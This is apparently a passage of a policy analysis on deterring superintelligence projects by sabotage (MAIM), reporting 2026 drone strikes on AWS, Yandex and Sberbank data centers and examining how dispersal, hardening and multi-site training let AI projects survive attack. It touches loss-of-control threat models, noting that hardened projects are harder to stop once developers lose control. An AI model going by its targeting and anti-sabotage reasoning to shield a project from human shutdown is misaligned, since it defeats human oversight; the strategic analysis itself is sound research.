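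Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Unlike MAD, which works through retaliation, MAIM works through preemption. A rival attacks a project because of what the project is about to produce, and needs no second strike. Whether the victim can identify the attacker also matters little, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project either way. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

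Hendrycks and Khoja also treat hardening as a costly signal of intent, since a government that fortifies its project has less money for research. If it also dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation, its rivals have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence and can justify stronger measures.

The reply deals with the missing second strike, but it gives up most of the support that MAIM might have drawn from the nuclear precedent. Iran is a discouraging substitute, because the threat of attack didn't stop it from enriching uranium under a mountain, and the United States eventually attacked. Treating hardening as a sign of aggression is also risky. Wohlstetter wanted both sides to shelter their bombers partly because a shelter makes its owner less nervous. The owner of a data center may harden it against terrorists, or against attacks like those of 2026, and a rival can't tell the motive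 from the hardening alone. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger when the owner also refuses inspection.

### What a saboteur can threaten

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote on this point, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one that presses on and suffers sabotage. It therefore has little to lose by pressing on, even if sabotage usually works.

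A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, helps to show how much this matters. Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike that will succeed with probability π. It gains V if the strike succeeds, suffers damage D from retaliation if the strike fails, and pays I to make the attempt. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

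If I is 1, D is 1,000 and π is 0.1, then V* is 9,010, so the country should attack only if it values success at more than 9,000 times the cost of trying.

The same formula can describe a superintelligence project with a one-in-ten chance of escaping sabotage. If sabotage stops the project and does no other harm, D is zero and V* is 10. A government that valued superintelligence at more than ten times the cost of the project would go ahead, even though it expected to fail. The benefits that Hendrycks and his coauthors describe would be worth far more than that.

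David Abecassis makes a related argument in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that he will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces him that he will be worse off even if he succeeds. Abecassis thinks sabotage can delay an AI project but not stop it, because developers can resume from a saved copy of the partly trained model and an attack is unlikely to reach all their hardware. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing. To deter a determined government, rivals would probably have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets other than AI. That would raise D in the formula but also make a wider war more likely. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of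 advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Sabotage warns a rival that worse may follow, and the threat of sabotage forces the rival to spend money on protection. If governments threaten to sabotage projects that use the riskiest methods, developers may choose safer ones. They also say that many of the dangers critics raise, such as attacks based on bad intelligence, come from any race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. This defense is reasonable, but slowing a rival down is much less than the "assured malfunction" in MAIM's name.

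The milder kinds of sabotage may also stop working. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They expect large state-backed projects to improve their security, perhaps by using many AIs to fix flaws in their software. If a project could resist both cyberattacks and covert sabotage, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this "dangerously unstable". A government might wrongly believe that a rival was training its most advanced model in a certain data center, fire on the site and risk nuclear war. They don't rule out deterrence, because an open race could also lead to war and they can't say which is more dangerous.

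Their argument creates a problem for MAIM. Every AI company has good reason to keep out hackers, if only to stop them from copying its model weights, but better security could leave a frightened rival with no option but missiles. Arnold describes how both governments might then reason like the men in Wohlstetter's gun duel. Each expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each considers attacking first.

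### How much time an attack would buy

A 2026 quantitative model roughly estimates the delay. It assumes that a country reaches superintelligence once it has enough effective computing power, which combines the number and quality of its chips with improvements in software. China's share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 14 percent at the start to 9 percent by the time of the attack. The attacker destroys 50 to 90 percent of a country's AI computing power, and in some versions also cuts off the supply of new chips or keeps destroying new data centers. The defender keeps building at its planned pace, whatever the cost.

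Destroying existing data centers achieves little in this model, because so much new computing power keeps arriving. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, doubles it every year, and loses 90 units in an attack. If its suppliers still deliver the 100 new units due over the next year, it ends the year with 110 units instead of 200. A year later it has 310 instead of 400, which puts it less than five months behind.

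Cutting off the supply of chips has a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but only if the attacker acts early. By the time there is strong evidence that a project is dangerous, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking data centers and suppliers together remains effective for longer, and destroying new data centers as they open works best. But no attack in the last year of development delays superintelligence by more than three years. The overall estimate is one to five years. A government can recover much of that time by giving 90 percent of its surviving computing power to its leading company, which almost cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centers and suppliers.

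These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the defender keeps building. Investors and insurers might not want to pay for data centers that a rival keeps destroying, in which case the delay would be longer unless the government paid instead. The model also assumes that AI speeds up its own software research, which shortens the delay. If progress depends more on chips than the model assumes, destroying them would cause a longer delay. The model covers only attacks on computing power, so it is little help in judging espionage or sanctions.

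A delay of one to five years could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or to make AI safer. But the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power, and would probably have no one left to negotiate with. The Pentagon also estimated a delay of a year or two for Iran, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### RAND's case for protection

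RAND, which urged the Air Force in the 1950s to protect its bombers, has published two proposals to protect AI instead of leaving it exposed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. He also doubts that the threat is believable, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. And a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry.

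Mazarr would have the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because promises alone would not be enough, the United States would also hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI infrastructure, closely monitor Chinese progress, and avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so that no single advance would give one country complete dominance. His plan depends a good deal on this forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja think a lead of a few months could become decisive once AIs do the research themselves, and a promise of restraint would do little to reassure a government that agreed with them.

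In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put less weight on who reaches AGI first. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new weapons that AI might give its adversaries. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not as a plan to win the AI race or slow it down.

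The countermeasures address the fear that drives MAIM. A country that could withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons for a few years would have less reason to bomb the rival's data centers. The countermeasures would fail if superintelligence overwhelmed all of them at once. Protecting AI projects from sabotage also has a drawback that bomber shelters did not have, because it makes it harder for outsiders to stop a project that its developers no longer control.

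## Attacks on data centers in 2026 and the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers in 2026. None was trying to stop a superintelligence project, so the attacks are little evidence of whether MAIM would work, but they are better evidence of how much damage a data center suffers and how its owner recovers. Russia fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers as early as 2022, but attacks on data centers became common only in 2026. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17.

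### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Drones struck AWS in Bahrain again in April.

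AWS already dispersed its customers' work to some extent. It divides each region into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centers, so that a customer's work can continue if one zone fails. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's admission on September 15 that the damage had reached several zones and exceeded what this design could withstand.

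AWS said at the same time that it could not restore data customers had stored only at two of the damaged facilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that the loss was larger, covering one zone in the UAE and every zone in Bahrain, and that recovery work in two other UAE zones was still unfinished after six months. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

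### Ukrainian and Russian data centers

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought the Kremlin wanted another way to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). In October Ukraine attacked data centers belonging to Yandex, which provides Russians with web search, taxis, maps, email and payments, and rents computing to many other businesses. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Kyiv called this a response to the Russian attacks.

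Drones hit Yandex data centers at Sasovo on October 8, at Kaluga on October 9 and near Vladimir on October 11. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely. Kaluga, a 63-megawatt site, lost several of its modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. People across Russia could not call a taxi, make payments or check their email, and banks, retailers and news sites that relied on Yandex's computers also had outages.

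Yandex had regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five. If the sites are equal, each must leave about a sixth of its capacity idle to make this possible. To cope with the loss of three sites, each would have to leave half of its capacity idle, which would be very expensive in peacetime. Yandex soon ran out of spare capacity and told its cloud customers to arrange backups with competitors.

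The main consumer services began to return within days. Yandex had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data by November 10, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). The other 2.84 percent was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Vedomosti (2026) reported that by December 2 the company had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its online storage service. An industry source quoted in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) thought deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months.

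Two of the three Yandex sites did both AI work and ordinary cloud computing. Sasovo housed two of the company's supercomputers and Vladimir a third, all built with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. Yandex uses these supercomputers to train its language models. According to Kommersant (2026), Yandex announced on October 26 that all three were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new sites, where they would soon be running. In November, the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration*, still described them as damaged. Yandex has an obvious interest in playing down its losses, and outsiders have little way to check its claims. Even by its own account, the machines were out of use for at least two weeks.

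On October 14, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building at Balakovo. Four days later, an attack damaged a site serving the social network VK, according to *Centra danych w Rosji* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. The Sberbank strike came closest to the kind of attack MAIM describes, and CNA presents it that way in the headline *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026). But Russia was not close to superintelligence. Estimates of its lag behind the United States and China range from nine months to five years. Ukraine's main aim was probably to hurt the Russian economy, with slower Russian AI development a welcome side effect.

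Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukraine's data centers even though many of its own were exposed to retaliation. This is weak evidence against the idea that shared vulnerability produces restraint, because the two countries had been at war for more than four years and had already attacked each other's power plants and refineries.

Russia responded by spreading out its computing. Yandex is moving its cloud service to a growing number of separate sites and now turns on backups by default. Tom's Hardware calls the sites secret in the headline of *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Some Russian companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*. A site in Kazakhstan would have extra protection because Ukraine has good reason not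 to bomb a neutral country.

Stan (2026) reports in *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească* that President Putin also signed a decree requiring owners of private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity to keep the country's IT running. If ten equal sites each keep 10 percent free and one is lost, the other nine have just enough room for its work, but they could not make up for the loss of three sites.

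### The plan for Abu Dhabi

The UAE has more at stake than Yandex did. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, it announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with about 80 times the power capacity of the Kaluga site. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026.

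In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Iran did not carry out this threat, but in October its security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed.

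The UAE had begun to rethink the campus soon after the March attacks. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September 11 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites six anonymous people familiar with the project, including an American official and industry executives. They said the single 10-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The table groups the measures they described.

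| Measure | Kind of protection | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Many sites instead of one campus | Dispersal | No single attack stops most of the computing |
| Some data centers underground | Hardening | Earth and concrete absorb part of a blast |
| The most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains | Hardening | Deeper cover for a small part of the system |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Hardening | A nearby explosion does less damage |
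| Interceptors against drones and missiles | Active defense | Fewer weapons arrive |
| Electronic jamming | Active defense | Fewer weapons find their target |
| Backup power and cooling | Hardening, in a loose sense | Undamaged chips keep running |

Burial makes more sense here than for the projects Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind, because the UAE apparently wants to bury only part of its network. Military records probably need far less power and cooling than a training cluster, so they are easier to put inside a mountain. The UAE also has to withstand Iranian drones and missiles rather than the bunker-busting bombs the United States dropped on Fordow. However, its mountains are all in the north and northeast, and most of the country is flat desert.

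A drone that active defenses bring down can still cause damage, as one did in Bahrain. Brookings warns that hardening and air defenses are costly and may not reliably protect a data center from a long campaign of cheap drones or from the loss of outside power. Dispersal makes active defense more expensive because interceptors that could all guard one campus have to be divided among many sites.

The first phase will stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack, so a fifth of the planned capacity will still be in one place. Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned, but that its details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. G42's statement may be consistent with the sources' account, because the sources expect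 the first phase to go ahead and most of the changes to affect later construction.

### What can move and what can't

Model weights are quick to copy. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up two bytes, fills two terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy to another site in less than half an hour. A checkpoint is several times larger because it also holds the information needed to continue training, but the owner can copy it the same way. The owner can therefore keep copies in several places before an attack, as the AWS and Yandex customers with backups did. However, every extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights from.

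Inference can also move to another site if that site already has the model and enough free chips. Brookings notes that inference works better close to its users, because they are waiting for an answer, while a company can put training almost anywhere. Within the UAE, distance hardly matters, because a signal can cross the country through optical fiber in a few milliseconds. A dispersed network therefore suits domestic inference well. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models.

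A data center's buildings and power supply are fixed in place, and large numbers of chips are hard to move. Yandex apparently moved three supercomputers in about two weeks, but these were modest machines, which ServerNews (2026) lists as 101st, 134th and 161st in a June ranking of the world's supercomputers. Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana is much larger, with the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and a power draw of some 751 megawatts. Even if its owners could move all the processors, they would need another site with enough power and cooling to run them.

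### Ten weapons against one site or ten

An example shows what dispersal adds. Suppose an attacker has ten weapons, each with an independent 0.3 chance of disabling the site it is aimed at. If all the computing is at one site, it survives only if all ten weapons fail, and the probability of that is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Now suppose the owner divides the same computing equally among ten sites, and the attacker aims one weapon at each.

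| Outcome | One site | Ten equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of capacity left | 3% | 70% |
| Chance that at least half is left | 3% | 95% |
| Chance that nothing is left | 97% | Less than 0.001% |
| Chance that everything keeps running | 3% | 3% |

Dispersal greatly improves the first three results but does not change the last, because everything keeps running only if all ten weapons fail, no matter how many sites there are. The average matters most for inference, because a company with 70 percent of its chips can still answer most requests, or answer all of them more slowly. But a training run that needs every site is almost certain to be interrupted, and must then resume from a checkpoint.

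The example assumes that any hit disables a whole site, which overstates the damage to a large campus. At Kaluga, some modules kept working after the attack. If a hit disabled only a tenth of the campus, ten weapons aimed at ten different parts of it would leave 70 percent working on average, the same as with ten separate sites. Dispersal would then help mainly by reducing dependence on systems that the parts of a campus share, such as power or cooling, so backup power and cooling could help the UAE as much as thicker concrete.

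Real weapons do not succeed or fail independently either. A defense that fails against one drone may fail against the rest of the raid, and dispersed sites with identical defenses could share a weakness.

### Training one model at several sites

Whether a training run needs every site depends on how its developers set it up. In the usual method, groups of chips work on different pieces of data, and each group calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then combine their results before any of them starts the next step, so if one group drops out, the others have to wait.

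Distance slows the exchange because connections between sites carry much less data than those inside a building. For the same trillion-weight model, exchanging two terabytes between two sites over a link that carries one terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If the sites do this after every step, the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, and the chips do nothing while they wait, then the chips are idle for 16 of every 26 seconds, or about 62 percent of the time. Exchanging results only once every 100 steps reduces the idle time to less than 2 percent.

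In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine what the copies have learned. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the finished model may be worse for the same amount of computation. In *Streaming DiLoCo*, published in 2025, Arthur Douillard and colleagues had the sites exchange one part of the model at a time while training continued. This cut the bandwidth needed by about a factor of 100 and produced models of similar quality. Those models had at most a few billion weights, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show how well the method works for the largest models.

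Developers can also keep the copies of a model in step while training across several data centers, if the connections are fast enough. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models this way, according to its 2025 technical report. When a block of chips failed, the system dropped that block and continued with the rest at about 97 percent of normal speed. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the run had waited for replacement chips. These were everyday breakdowns affecting a small share of the chips, and the loss of a whole site would be much harder to handle.

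Dispersal helps a training run much more if the run can continue with fewer chips. Suppose the ten-site run has 70 days left when an attack disables three sites. If its developers save a checkpoint every hour and keep copies at several sites, they lose at most an hour of finished work. The remaining seven sites would need about 100 days to finish instead of 70, provided the developers can divide the work among them efficiently. If the run had been at a single site, the checkpoint could survive just as well, but the developers would have to find or build another data center before they could resume the run.
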